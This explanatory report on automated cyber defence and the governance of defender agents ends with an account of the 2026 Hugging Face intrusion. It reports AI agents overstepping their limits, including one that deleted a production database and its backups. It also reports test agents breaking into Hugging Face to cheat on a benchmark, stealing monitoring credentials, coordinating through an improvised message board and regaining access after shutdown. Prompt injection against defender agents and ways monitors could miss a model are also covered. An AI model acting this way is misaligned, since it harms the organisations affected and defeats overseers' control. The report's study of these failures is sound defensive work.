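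The evidence that rushed patches caused the US outages is suggestive but thin. Banks and the NSA reportedly told Congress that rushed fixes were to blame, but that account comes from three unnamed people, and The Next Web had not verified it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*). Anne Neuberger, a former White House security official, only suspects that patches caused the NSA's outage (Singh, *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*). IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?* lists the causes the organisations gave, including a network malfunction at the FAA, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase and an internal update at Apple. The last two could have involved a rushed patch, but nobody has shown that they did.

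The pressure on the people installing patches is much better documented. Stanciuc reports that Microsoft fixed about 1,400 flaws in its October update, compared with about 170 a year earlier. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) puts the November figure at more than 1,200. Bank of America used 3,000 of its own staff and hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Claude Mythos had exposed.

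Two people Forlini interviewed disagree about whether this is a failure. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, says that whoever approves a patch sees the recommendation but not the other systems the patch will affect. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compares the outages to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than a collapse. His comparison fits a flaw that attackers are about to exploit. But attackers are known to have exploited hardly any of the published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, so many patches could probably have waited for a proper test.

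In all these cases, people installed the patches. Harm by defender agents is so far better documented on practice networks, where one agent locked itself out permanently and others broke the services they were protecting. The closest thing to a claim about a real network came from Markwayne Mullin, the US homeland security secretary. Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) reports him saying that someone in the technology industry had blamed programs that rewrite and fix themselves. He offered no evidence, and the newspaper notes that the FAA's problem seems to have been an old router. Gulf News' *Microsoft reveals how July software bug triggered global outage* reports that Microsoft ruled out AI agents as a cause of its own outage.

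An agent can quickly do damage while trying to repair a system. Vallas's *Containing AI agents of chaos* describes an agent at the company PocketOS that was trying to fix what looked like a configuration or password problem. It found a credential in an unrelated file, used it to reach the live customer database, and deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds. Defender agents do similar repair work, often with more access.

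### Setting off the defence on purpose

An attacker may be able to use a system's own defence to block its legitimate users, without breaking in. For example, if a system locks an account for 15 minutes after five wrong passwords, anyone who knows the account names of a company's 1,000 employees can keep them all locked out by entering 5,000 wrong passwords every 15 minutes, or fewer than six a second.

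Better detection does not solve this problem, because someone really is attacking the accounts and the rule responds as its author intended. The threshold rule also fails, because it depends on containment stopping the harm, and here containment causes it. A designer has to compare the damage an attacker could do by triggering the response as often as possible with the damage the response prevents.

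A defence can often do less harm by choosing a different target for its response. The company could block the address that sends the wrong passwords and leave the employees' accounts open. However, an attacker can spread the attempts over many addresses. Some kinds of internet traffic also allow a sender to forge the return address, so a rule that blocks hostile addresses might block an innocent supplier. Many organisations therefore keep a list of machines and partners that no automatic rule may block, but if an intruder takes over a machine on the list, the defence will not remove them from it.

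False alarms can also wear people down. Axelsson repeats old advice from the security literature that a burglar should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. An attacker on a network could set off harmless-looking alarms for weeks, until the owner raises the threshold or switches off the automatic response, and then begin the real intrusion.

In a shared defence, one warning can reach thousands of organisations. On October 21, 2026, the US cybersecurity agency urged organisations to install fixes for serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used to build websites, or take vulnerable systems offline. Researchers' AI systems had helped to find the flaws. IBTimes UK lists banks, airlines, telecommunications companies and government services among those affected. This warning was true, and people decided how to respond. If programs authorised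 in advance to respond to such warnings had acted on a forged one, they could have taken the same services offline in seconds. Receivers that test a warning on their own software, as in Vigilante, are much harder to fool.

### Misleading a defender that reads

A defender agent built on a language model can mistake an intruder's words for its owner's instructions, a weakness that a counter or a fixed script does not have. The model receives both as text, and an intruder can write some of the text in the log entries, file names, emails and web requests that the agent reads to work out what is happening. Security researchers call an attempt to exploit this weakness "prompt injection".

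Misleading text could make the agent overlook an intrusion or disconnect a healthy server as if it were dangerous. An attacker can also set off containment deliberately by tripping a fixed rule, but misleading an agent can do more damage because the agent may take any action available to it, not just one response chosen in advance by the rule's author.

Darktrace sells AI-based defence, and its *7 MCP risks CISOs should consider and how to prepare* recommends treating all outside content as untrusted and filtering an agent's inputs and outputs. Input filtering has the same weakness as virus signatures, because an attacker can word a misleading message in endless ways. Output filtering is more promising, because a fixed program can check whether a proposed action is on a short list, regardless of why the model proposed it. If the only action available is a one-hour throttle, an attacker who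 completely deceives the model still gains very little.

A designer can also keep the attacker's words away from the part of the agent that acts. One model could read the logs and pass only a few fixed items, such as the name of the machine and one of five types of alarm, to a second program that chooses the response. This loses some of the precision that was the reason for using a language model, because the second program never sees the details. An attacker could still deceive the first model, but the worst that model could then do is report the wrong machine or type of alarm.

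### Safeguards and where they fail

Staged release is the obvious remedy for a fault like CrowdStrike's, which crashed machines almost immediately. If the first stage had contained 1 per cent of the machines that crashed, about 85,000 would have gone down instead of 8.5 million. However, staging delays protection for the machines in later stages. An hour's delay matters little for most new rules, but an emergency filter against a worm as fast as Slammer is useless unless it reaches everyone at once.

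Gradual release also misses faults that take a long time to appear. The Microsoft 365 outage of November 12 began with a defect in a July fix for the gateway servers that connect users to Microsoft's services. Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage* reports that the change ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Microsoft's load tests had focused on weaker hardware, but the defect was worse on newer machines. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a combination of reduced capacity, traffic redirected from Teams, and the busiest hours of the North American day.

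The same outage shows why a defence needs a cap on how many machines it can affect. When a gateway server stopped responding, Microsoft's systems automatically sent its users to healthy servers. This usually prevents an outage, but the extra load made the next servers fail, and within two hours more than 80 per cent were unresponsive. With a fifth of the servers left, each would have faced five times its normal traffic. A defence that quarantines servers also shifts their load onto the rest, so the cap should depend on the remaining capacity as well as the number of machines that look infected.

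A cap on how many machines the defence can isolate per hour also limits the harm an attacker can do by triggering containment. But the defence can't contain an attacker or a worm that takes over machines faster than the cap lets it isolate them. Separate caps can also add up. If 10,000 organisations each let their defender isolate 20 machines an hour, one false warning that reaches them all can take 200,000 machines offline within an hour. Preventing this requires a shared count across all the defenders, but anyone who can tamper with that count can stop them all from acting.

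Automatic expiry ends a defensive action after a set time unless there is a reason to renew it. The Welchia worm provides a rough test. Van Dussen, who had followed the clean-up since August, estimated in *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath* (2004) that people removed the worm from only 20 to 30 per cent of infected machines. After January 1 the remaining copies deleted themselves as the machines restarted, and traffic returned to normal. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests that the expiry date removed more copies than administrators did. The expiry date was still much too late, because the worm had by then been clogging networks for over four months.

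An intruder can wait for a short quarantine to end. The defence can make this harder by checking the machine before reconnecting it and extending the quarantine if signs of intrusion remain. Automatic expiry therefore best suits throttles and temporary blocks, because a mistaken one ends on its own and a patient attacker gains only a little time. It does not undo lasting harm, such as a deleted file or a missed hospital appointment.

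Rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, often fails when it is most needed. A computer that crashes every time it starts may not run long enough to download a correction. Microsoft could not quickly reverse a change several months old with its usual methods, and the servers engineers restored failed again under the backlog of requests. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the backups along with the data. Undoing a security patch also reopens the flaw it closed. An action is reversible only if someone has practised reversing it and the defence itself cannot reach the backups.

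Narrow permissions would have prevented the PocketOS accident. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* summarises the NCSC's advice to give an agent only the access it needs for the shortest possible time, use temporary credentials, and start with small trials of clearly defined tasks. The NCSC also tells organisations to plan for attackers manipulating an agent and to decide beforehand who can stop it.

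This advice creates a problem for defenders, because a defence with little access protects little. On the practice networks, a defender confined to one machine achieved little. The solution is to limit what the agent can do instead of where it can act. An agent that may isolate any laptop but delete nothing has a wide reach and few ways to cause lasting harm. Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy* recommends starting with tightly limited actions and adding more as confidence in the system grows. It also warns that without a clear picture of the network, AI-driven defence may become "automated guesswork". An agent permitted to isolate only office computers can still halt work on a hospital ward if the inventory lists the ward's monitoring station as an office computer.

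An independent check could catch such a mistake, for instance by looking at what the computer has been connecting to instead of relying on the inventory. CrowdStrike's validator failed because it was not independent. It used the same wrong count of 21 as the file it was checking, so running it again would have given the same result. Loading the file on one real Windows computer and triggering the new rule would have exposed the fault.

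A second language model that reads the same logs is a weak check on an agent's decisions, because the same deceptive text may mislead both. Combining a language model with fixed rules works better, as Yang's tests of filters suggested. A rule against disconnecting a ward's monitoring equipment will sometimes block a disconnection that is right, but nothing an intruder writes in a log can override it.

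## Who gives the orders and what may be delegated

A hospital that forbids its automated defence from disconnecting ward equipment must also decide who may override the rule and how the defence will reach that person at night. Under approval, a person agrees to each action before the defence takes it. Under a veto, the defence acts unless someone watching it steps in. Under standing authority, it acts within limits people set beforehand and reports afterwards.

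Most organisations will need all three, because the right arrangement depends mainly on what the action could do. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI systems into five levels of autonomy and assigns the highest risk to the top level, where a system plans, acts and learns continuously. But a ten-line script with permission to shut down a hospital's network would rank well below that level and could do far more damage than a highly capable agent that can only email the administrator.

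### What each arrangement asks of people

An administrator who has to approve an action may know things that aren't in the logs, such as that an odd midnight login belongs to an engineer who flew to Singapore yesterday. But waiting for approval slows the response. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems points out in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a working system offline can still take an hour.

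An attacker can also overload the approver. If each check takes ten minutes, one person can check six alarms an hour. An attacker who first sets off 60 harmless alarms gets a ten-hour head start if the approver takes them in order. Under that pressure, the approver may start agreeing to everything, so that approval still adds delay but no longer involves any judgement.

A veto can work in two ways. The defence can announce an action and wait a few minutes for objections, but the intruder can use that time. Or it can act at once and let a person undo the action, which is safe only if the action is reversible. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so nobody could have vetoed it.

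Either way, someone has to monitor the agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC wants named people to be responsible for an agent's operation, with real-time monitoring and a way to halt the agent immediately. DIGIT adds that organisations should be able to analyse an agent's activity, including its transcripts, in near real time and later. Unlike halting a travel-booking agent, halting a defender agent lets an intruder carry on while the defence is off, so a halt should leave the simple containment rules running.

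Under standing authority, people approve an action before it is needed. They can take weeks to decide, ask ward staff what might go wrong and rehearse the action. But they can't consider the circumstances on the night it is used, and a report afterwards helps only if someone reads it in time to correct a mistake.

### How long an attack leaves for a decision

CrowdStrike's 2025 average time for an intruder to get from a first foothold to another machine or a higher level of access was 29 minutes. This is a useful yardstick because containment gets much harder once the intruder has spread. The table compares it with other published times. The comparison assumes that the alarm goes off as soon as the attack starts, that approval takes an hour, as in Roth's example, that a veto period lasts five minutes, and that a system with standing authority acts in ten seconds.

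| Attack | Time available | Approval | Veto period | Standing authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest spread that CrowdStrike recorded in 2025 | 27 seconds | Too late | Too late | In time |
| Internet provider, until attackers were querying subscriber records | 7 minutes | Too late | In time | In time |
| Average spread in 2025 | 29 minutes | Too late | In time | In time |
| Some ARTEX intrusions, until privileged access | Just under 3 hours | In time | In time | In time |

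Alarms usually come later than this, so real defenders have less time. In the Barracuda case, nobody noticed the intruder for 44 hours, so faster approval would not have helped during that time.

The average also hides a lot of variation. Suppose an intruder who has not yet spread is equally likely to do so in any given minute, however long they have been inside. The chance that they have spread within *t* minutes is then

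1 − e^(−*t*/29)

This gives 87 per cent for an hour's delay, 16 per cent for five minutes and 0.6 per cent for ten seconds.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much harm the person's judgement prevents. In the earlier hospital example, a missed attack did 1,000 units of harm, isolating a laptop cost 1 unit and closing the hospital's network cost 500. Suppose that the person recognises nine in ten false alarms and never dismisses a real attack, and that an intruder who has already spread does the full 1,000 units of harm whatever the defence does next. The action costs the same whether or not the alarm is real, and the delay before an immediate action is short enough to ignore. The average cost per alarm is then:

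| Response | Isolating a laptop, 1 per cent of alarms real | Closing the hospital network, 60 per cent of alarms real |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 600 |
| Act at once | 1 | 500 |
| Ask a person who answers in 5 minutes | 1.7 | 415 |
| Ask a person who answers in an hour | 8.8 | 844 |

The defence should isolate the laptop without human approval. Before closing the network, it should get approval from someone who can answer within five minutes. Waiting an hour for approval is worse than doing nothing, because the hospital usually suffers the attack and then loses its network as well.

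In practice, closing the network late would still prevent some harm, so 844 is too high. But the comparison suggests that if a hospital insists on approval for drastic actions, it should pay for someone who can answer within minutes.

### Why the NCSC thinks defenders cannot copy attackers

The NCSC's Dave Chismon begins *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) with a maxim he credits to security researcher Halvar Flake: an attacker's problems are always technical and a defender's are always political. An attacker mostly has to answer technical questions, such as whether they have a working exploit for a flaw.

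In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), Martin reports Chismon's argument that those questions suit automation. An agent can try an exploit, check whether it worked and try again. Defenders often have no such signal, because a network that shows no sign of attack may still contain an undetected intruder.

Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. A failed attack may achieve nothing, but a defender works on live systems that the organisation depends on. A patch can take down the service that staff use to connect from home, and a new firewall rule can break part of the business. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. To some board members, he writes, a defensive mistake that shuts down the company's systems would look much like an attack.

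The argument about success signals is strong for live response. On the practice networks, alias2-mini's defence of the healthcare provider looked successful, but the network's existing protections were mostly responsible for the result. The argument is weaker for hardening and repair, where a defender can replay the attack to see whether it still works, as COHORT does.

In Global Security Mag's *"AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders", UK official warns*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs objects that attackers cannot simply set an agent loose either. An agent that scans the wrong target or exposes its operator can get the operator arrested, whereas an engineer whose AI breaks the company's remote access is more likely to face an outage review, discipline or a lawsuit. The risk of arrest constrains criminals whom the police can reach, but it matters much less to a group working for its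 own government.

Chismon still thinks defenders can automate a good deal, starting with low-risk uses such as summarising threat intelligence for analysts. He proposes judging the risk of automating an action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Isolating one office laptop is low-risk by all five criteria. It affects one machine and one person's work, no patient depends on the laptop, the result is easy to predict, and an administrator can undo it. Blocking a port across the whole hospital is riskier because of its reach, and its effects are also hard to predict if nobody knows everything that uses the port.

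According to ITPro, the lowest-risk actions are often those that advise a person without changing the system. All five tests measure the risk of acting, but a hospital also has to consider the risk of waiting.

### The Five Eyes guidance

The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK) are stricter. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), they tell organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to let an agent take a high-impact action without a person's prior approval. They want such checks wherever a mistake could do serious harm, for example before an agent resets systems, sends data out of the network or deletes critical records.

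Designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. The agencies warn that agents can pursue a goal in ways nobody intended. For example, an agent told to keep a server running as much as possible might switch off security updates to avoid restarts. If it could also choose when to ask permission, it might class the change as routine and make it without asking.

The agencies also want delegated authority to expire, with a record of who granted it, and they forbid agents to change their own permissions. An agent that checks its permissions only at startup could use a permission that an administrator has since withdrawn, so the agencies recommend checking at every request.

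A request to delete logs should wait for a person's approval. In one of the guidance's scenarios, an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. An intruder who hijacked a defender agent could use the same trick to hide the break-in.

The agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree on decisions with moderate stakes, and requiring a person's approval as well when the stakes are high. Agreement adds little assurance if the agents share a model and therefore its mistakes, as Yang's tests of paired filters suggested.

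Taken literally, the guidance would rule out most defender agents on critical systems, which often most need a fast response. But it deals mainly with agents built on language models, so a fixed script could hold authority that the agencies would deny to such an agent. The agent could investigate and recommend an action, and the script could carry it out if the action was on a short list and met conditions that the script could check.

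The agencies also want an agent to stop and ask a person when it is uncertain. This is sensible for most agents, but an attacker can make a defender agent uncertain by planting contradictory evidence, then continue the attack until the person answers. While it waits, the agent should be able to take a mild, reversible action such as throttling the suspect account.

### A sample delegation table for a hospital

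*Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) examines defences that can act without a person assigning each task. CSET's summary of that work, *Autonomous Cyber Defense*, reports that experts disagree about which tasks such agents should have and where they should operate. A hospital can settle this for its own network by writing down what it delegates. The limits in the following table are invented for illustration, and a real hospital would need to set its own.

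| Action | Trigger | Limit | Who may override | When the authority lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle a staff account | Unusual burst of requests | 50 accounts at once, and no more than 5 in one department | IT help desk | After 1 hour |
| Isolate an office laptop | Login to a decoy account, or two different kinds of alarm | 20 laptops an hour, never ward equipment | IT duty officer | After 4 hours, if a new scan finds nothing |
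| Lock an administrator's account | Someone tries to copy the account's password from a machine's memory | Two emergency accounts always stay open | Head of security | When the administrator has a new password |
| Cut a scanner's internet connection | Data going to an unapproved address | Connections inside the hospital stay up | Senior radiographer on shift | After 30 minutes |
| Disconnect the patient-record system | Signs of ransomware on its servers | The duty doctor and the head of security must both approve | Either of them | After 2 hours, unless both renew it |
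| Delete data, wipe a machine or change a medical device's settings | None | Never automatic | Nobody | No authority exists |

The whole table would also expire after 90 days, so that someone has to check whether it still fits the hospital.

Suppose that at 3:10 one morning an intruder on a finance laptop tries to copy a technician's password from its memory. The defence locks the technician's account. A minute later the intruder tries another stolen password, this one for a decoy account, and the defence isolates the laptop, still without having to wake anyone.

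At 3:20, files on the patient-record server start becoming unreadable, because the intruder had reached it before the first alarm. The defence isn't allowed to disconnect the server by itself, so it calls both approvers. The duty doctor answers in two minutes, but the head of security doesn't answer.

The table has no rule for when an approver doesn't answer. Each approver needs a deputy, and the hospital has to decide what happens if neither answers. It could, for example, let the defence block changes to the stored records for 15 minutes. Doctors could still look up a patient's allergies but would have to write new prescriptions on paper. That is a serious disruption, but much less harmful than losing the records.

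The limit per department stops the defence from throttling 50 accounts in the emergency department at once.

In the table, a radiographer can override the defence because they know whether a patient is in the scanner. Axios quotes Michael Sulmeyer, a former US assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, who wants companies to treat cyber defence as an operational problem and not leave it to the IT department. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC tells organisations to decide who owns an agent, who approves its access, who monitors it and who reviews incidents. The hospital would need to add those names to the table.

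### Other people's machines

Every action in the table takes place on the hospital's own systems. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to access a computer knowing that one has no authority to do so, and that authority comes from whoever is entitled to control access to it. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act likewise prohibits unauthorised access. A hospital may therefore isolate its own laptop and refuse traffic from an attacker's server, but it may not break into that server to delete the stolen data.

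The reason for this is practical as well as legal. Attackers often work through machines they have hijacked. If the hospital's agent traced an intruder to a server and wiped it, the server might belong to a dental clinic, another of the attacker's victims.

The boundary also protects attackers. RUSI describes an attack that cancelled more than 800 operations in the UK and led to a national appeal for blood donors. Private security firms identified the group responsible within days, mapped its servers and followed the stolen patient data to the dark web, but the Computer Misuse Act did not allow them to disrupt the servers. Google and Microsoft have shut down networks of hijacked machines with permission from US courts, but they had to adapt ordinary civil lawsuits to get it.

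Consent can extend what a defence may lawfully do. For example, a manufacturer that maintains a hospital's scanners over the internet could agree by contract to let the hospital's defence cut off the manufacturer's remote access. In the UK's planned Cyber Shield, organisations would keep control of their own agents, which would avoid much of the problem.

An agent that acts only on its owner's machines can still have effects elsewhere. Suppose a power company's agent disconnects a link that a neighbouring country relies on to balance its grid. The company owns the switch, but the other country may lose electricity. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* warns that technically rational actions by defender agents can have effects across borders, and that international rules on sovereignty and responsibility depend on identifiable human intent. A written delegation would help because it records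 which people decided that the agent could open the switch.

### Court-approved removals and Japan's law

Governments can get permission to act on machines they do not own. In early 2021, attackers used flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email server program, to install small programs called web shells, which let an outsider control a server through a web page. Microsoft released patches on March 2, but these did not remove the web shells already installed.

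In April a federal court in Texas allowed the FBI to remove hundreds of web shells from servers in the United States without asking the owners first. According to the US Justice Department, the FBI copied each web shell as evidence and then sent a command through it that made the server delete it. The FBI did not patch the servers or search them for other malicious programs, and it tried to notify the owners afterwards.

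The FBI used the same approach against PlugX, a program that gives attackers control of Windows computers. French investigators had gained access to a server that controlled PlugX, which had a built-in command to delete itself. The FBI tested the command to make sure it would not affect anything else on the machines. The FBI then removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States under nine warrants, the first from August 2024. The last warrant expired on January 3, 2025.

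These warrants were much like rows in the delegation table. Each allowed one action against one kind of target for a limited time, although the authority came from a judge, not the owners. The process was slow, and the web shells stayed in place for more than a month after Microsoft released its patches. Courts can therefore help clean up after an attack, but this procedure would not stop one that spreads in 29 minutes.

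Japan's active cyber defence law, which parliament passed in May 2025, allows police officers to enter and disable servers that attackers are using, including servers abroad. The Self-Defense Forces can do the same in response to especially serious attacks. An independent commission normally has to approve the action first, but if there is no time to get approval, officials may act and notify the commission afterwards. They also have to consult the foreign minister before acting against a server abroad.

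The law takes effect in stages. The government opened a new National Cybersecurity Office in July 2025. Under the law, the power to disable servers had to start by November 2026, and the monitoring of internet traffic, meant to help find those servers, by November 2027. Japan thus lets officials, but no one else, act first in an emergency and have the action reviewed afterwards. The law gives a private company's defender agent no right to enter anyone else's server.

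The United States also wants to use agents beyond its own networks. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* reports that the White House promised in its March 2026 cyber strategy to adopt agentic AI for both "network defense and disruption". A strategy does not change the law on unauthorised access, so a private company would still need the owner's consent or other legal authority before disrupting someone else's machine.

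### Wide or narrow authority

The main argument for wide standing authority is speed. Rik Ferguson of Forescout, quoted in Professional Security, expects security teams working at human speed to struggle against attackers that find and exploit flaws at machine speed. The attack times support his view. Requiring approval for every action would give many intruders enough time to succeed, and some of the worst delays come at night, when the approver is asleep.

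By contrast, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues argue in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* that agentic AI is changing cyber operations faster than people are developing the means to control it. They call this gap a control deficit and attribute it partly to technical weaknesses, a lack of trust between operators and agents, and insufficient governance. Their concern is about agents that reason, so it applies less to a script that isolates laptops.

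Accountability is a weaker argument for narrow authority than it first appears. An approver with two minutes to get through 40 alarms is hardly making decisions, whereas the people who sign a delegation table have time to think and are named on it. Donald McFarlane of Xcape, also quoted by Global Security Mag, says liability should follow control, causation, intent and duty of care. An operator who gave an agent powerful credentials and too little supervision would then be responsible for negligent deployment, even if nobody approved the harmful action.

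Local knowledge is the better argument for letting staff override the defence. A hospital can record some of it in advance, such as which computers belong to a ward, but the record goes out of date when a nurse borrows an office laptop to replace a broken monitoring station. If nobody has recorded the change, the defence cannot take it into account, so a person on the ward should be able to reverse an automatic action quickly, without first having to convince the IT department.

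The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Krell wants organisations to approve classes of low-risk, reversible actions in advance, with tested ways to undo them, and to keep human approval for changes with broad or uncertain effects. Chismon also wants defenders to start with the least risky actions. They still disagree about actions that are both urgent and disruptive, such as disconnecting a hospital's patient records during a ransomware attack. Neither a fully automatic response nor an hour-long approval is good enough in that case. The hospital needs a person who can answer within minutes and a milder action to take while it waits.

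An organisation can also reduce the number of such decisions it has to make. Roth recommends "defensive minimalism", which means removing everything attackers can reach except the functions people need for their work. The organisation would need a reason to keep each open port, add-on and long-lived password. For example, if the hospital takes an old login page off the internet, nobody has to decide overnight whether to block it.

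Better evidence about side effects would justify delegating more. Chismon wants researchers to find ways to prove that supposedly low-risk actions are low-risk, ITPro reports. He asks, for instance, whether AI could examine a program and show every network connection it could ever make. A hospital with such a proof for all the software on a server could let a script block every other connection without fear of breaking anything. The AI would do its reasoning beforehand, and people could check the proof before authorising the script.

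## Stopping AI agents that have escaped control

An organisation under attack can remove an AI agent from its own network, but only someone who controls the machines running the agent can shut it down. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing the agents, which ran on its machines throughout, so it could have ended the attack at any moment, but it did not know the attack was happening.

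Hugging Face reconstructed the attack and concluded that the agents broke in to cheat on ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI system can find and exploit software flaws (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). An unreleased research model drove most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

### The attack from the defenders' side

The defenders had several chances to stop the agents. Most of the dates in the table come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

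| Date in 2026 | What the defenders noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of the July 5 response did not know how significant the messages were |
| June 27 | OpenAI's monitoring detected a scan of its research network | Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
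| July 5 | After an internal software server failed, responders found an unauthorised administrator account on it | OpenAI rebuilt the server, revoked the agents' credentials and restarted the tests on July 7 |
| By July 13 | Hugging Face detected the break-in | Its security team cut the agents' network access |
| July 19 | OpenAI's monitoring detected unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |

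Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some early signs and failed to act on others. The June 27 alert was correct, and the responders traced it to the test that caused it. They may not have been alarmed by a scan because the agents running it were supposed to hack. A fixed rule that paused any test caught scanning outside its own test machines would have stopped this one two weeks before the attack.

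In its July 5 repair, OpenAI closed the routes it knew about, but the agents found another flaw in the same server and were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. The repair also did nothing to stop the agents from sharing what they learned, and they soon built a new message board.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI with detecting the attack. The company uses language models to sort through its security records, and a combination of signals exposed the intrusion. Containment was much simpler. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the security team cut off the agents' network access, and the agents' last action came at 14:14 UTC on July 13. That was nearly 58 hours after they extracted the first secrets from Hugging Face's servers.

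Those hours covered a weekend. The agents first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server on Saturday afternoon and had administrative access to several groups of machines less than 13 hours later. That is slower than Slammer, and slow enough for a person on call to step in. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the delay was partly a staffing problem.

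Investigating the attack required more intelligence than stopping it. Hugging Face needed to work out which passwords the agents had touched from a log of more than 17,000 actions, some of them decoys. It first tried commercial language models, but their safeguards blocked its requests for containing real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have an open-weight model ready before an attack.

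OpenAI was slower to find out what had happened. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert from OpenAI's own monitoring led it to the agents. Before responders began stopping the tests, the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and had taken control of one of the machines running the test environment.

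OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials it had found among the agents' files. OpenAI discovered that its own agents were the attackers when it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

OpenAI needed time to shut everything down, even though it controlled every machine. By July 23 it believed it had stopped all work with the research model and related models, but on July 29 it found another version still in use. Stopping an agent also does not remove what it left behind. On July 19, agents running on a different model found keys and code from the earlier attack and used them to regain administrator access.

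Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI commissioned an independent analysis from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, but limited it to the events of July 7 to 13. The missed alert in June and the response on July 19 fall outside those dates, so the evidence about them comes mainly from OpenAI.

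### OpenAI's plan for automatic shutdown

OpenAI now aims to monitor every model it connects to tools. Its monitors examine both the model's actions and its chain of thought, the notes it writes as it works through a task. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the responders cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

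OpenAI is building a system that ends a test if nobody responds to the alert. Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a ‘kill switch’* describes the eventual goal as monitoring that can shut down dangerous activity by itself. Such monitoring would have standing authority to act against the company's own agents.

The 30-minute rule would have changed the outcome in June, because the responders knew the scan was real and would have had to pause the test. On July 19 it would have stopped the agents about two hours before they read the stored secrets, but only if a person or program had recognised that day's alert as serious. The rule covers only the most serious alerts, and this one concerned odd account activity with no obvious link to an attack.

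OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about the next incident because OpenAI has refined its methods for reviewing chains of thought with hindsight from this one. The July agents were also unusually easy to read. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one calling the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its notes. A model that learned to omit such remarks would be harder to catch.

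Automatic shutdown is still much easier to justify for a test than for a hospital network. Suppose that stopping a test costs $10,000 in wasted computing time and a break-in costs $10 million. By the rule for drastic actions in the hospital example, stopping is worthwhile whenever there is more than a 0.1 per cent chance that the alarm is real. A script can apply that threshold, and researchers can restart the test the next day. Automatic shutdown is harder to justify for a model that millions of customers rely on, because a mistake could disrupt all of their work at once.

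The agents must not be able to access the shutdown system. The July agents obtained credentials for a monitoring tool while looking for answers to a test. An agent trying to keep running would have a stronger reason to look for them, so the program that cuts the power should not depend on any account or server that the agents could take over.

A company also has to decide when to switch its agents back on. OpenAI restarted its tests too soon, two days after finding that agents had taken over a server. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty House Democrats have asked OpenAI to keep a later pause in place until there is independent oversight.

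Governments also want the power to order a shutdown. In July, two members of Congress proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the US Department of Homeland Security intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario" (Henrys, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*). The bill was pending in the House in September (The Indian Express, *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems*). The European Union has been able to order a model off its market since August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*).

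### Models that nobody can switch off

None of these measures works on a model that runs on an attacker's own machines. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded, and a government order to stop offering the model does not affect those copies either. The same is true of a commercial model if someone steals its weights, the numbers produced by training. GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because no outside company could block its work, and an attacker who downloads it gets the same freedom.

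OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open-source ones, to become about as capable as the July agents soon. Shutting agents down at the source will therefore work for a shrinking share of dangerous agents. Cloud companies can close the accounts of attackers who rent their machines, but attackers can also use computers they own or have hijacked.

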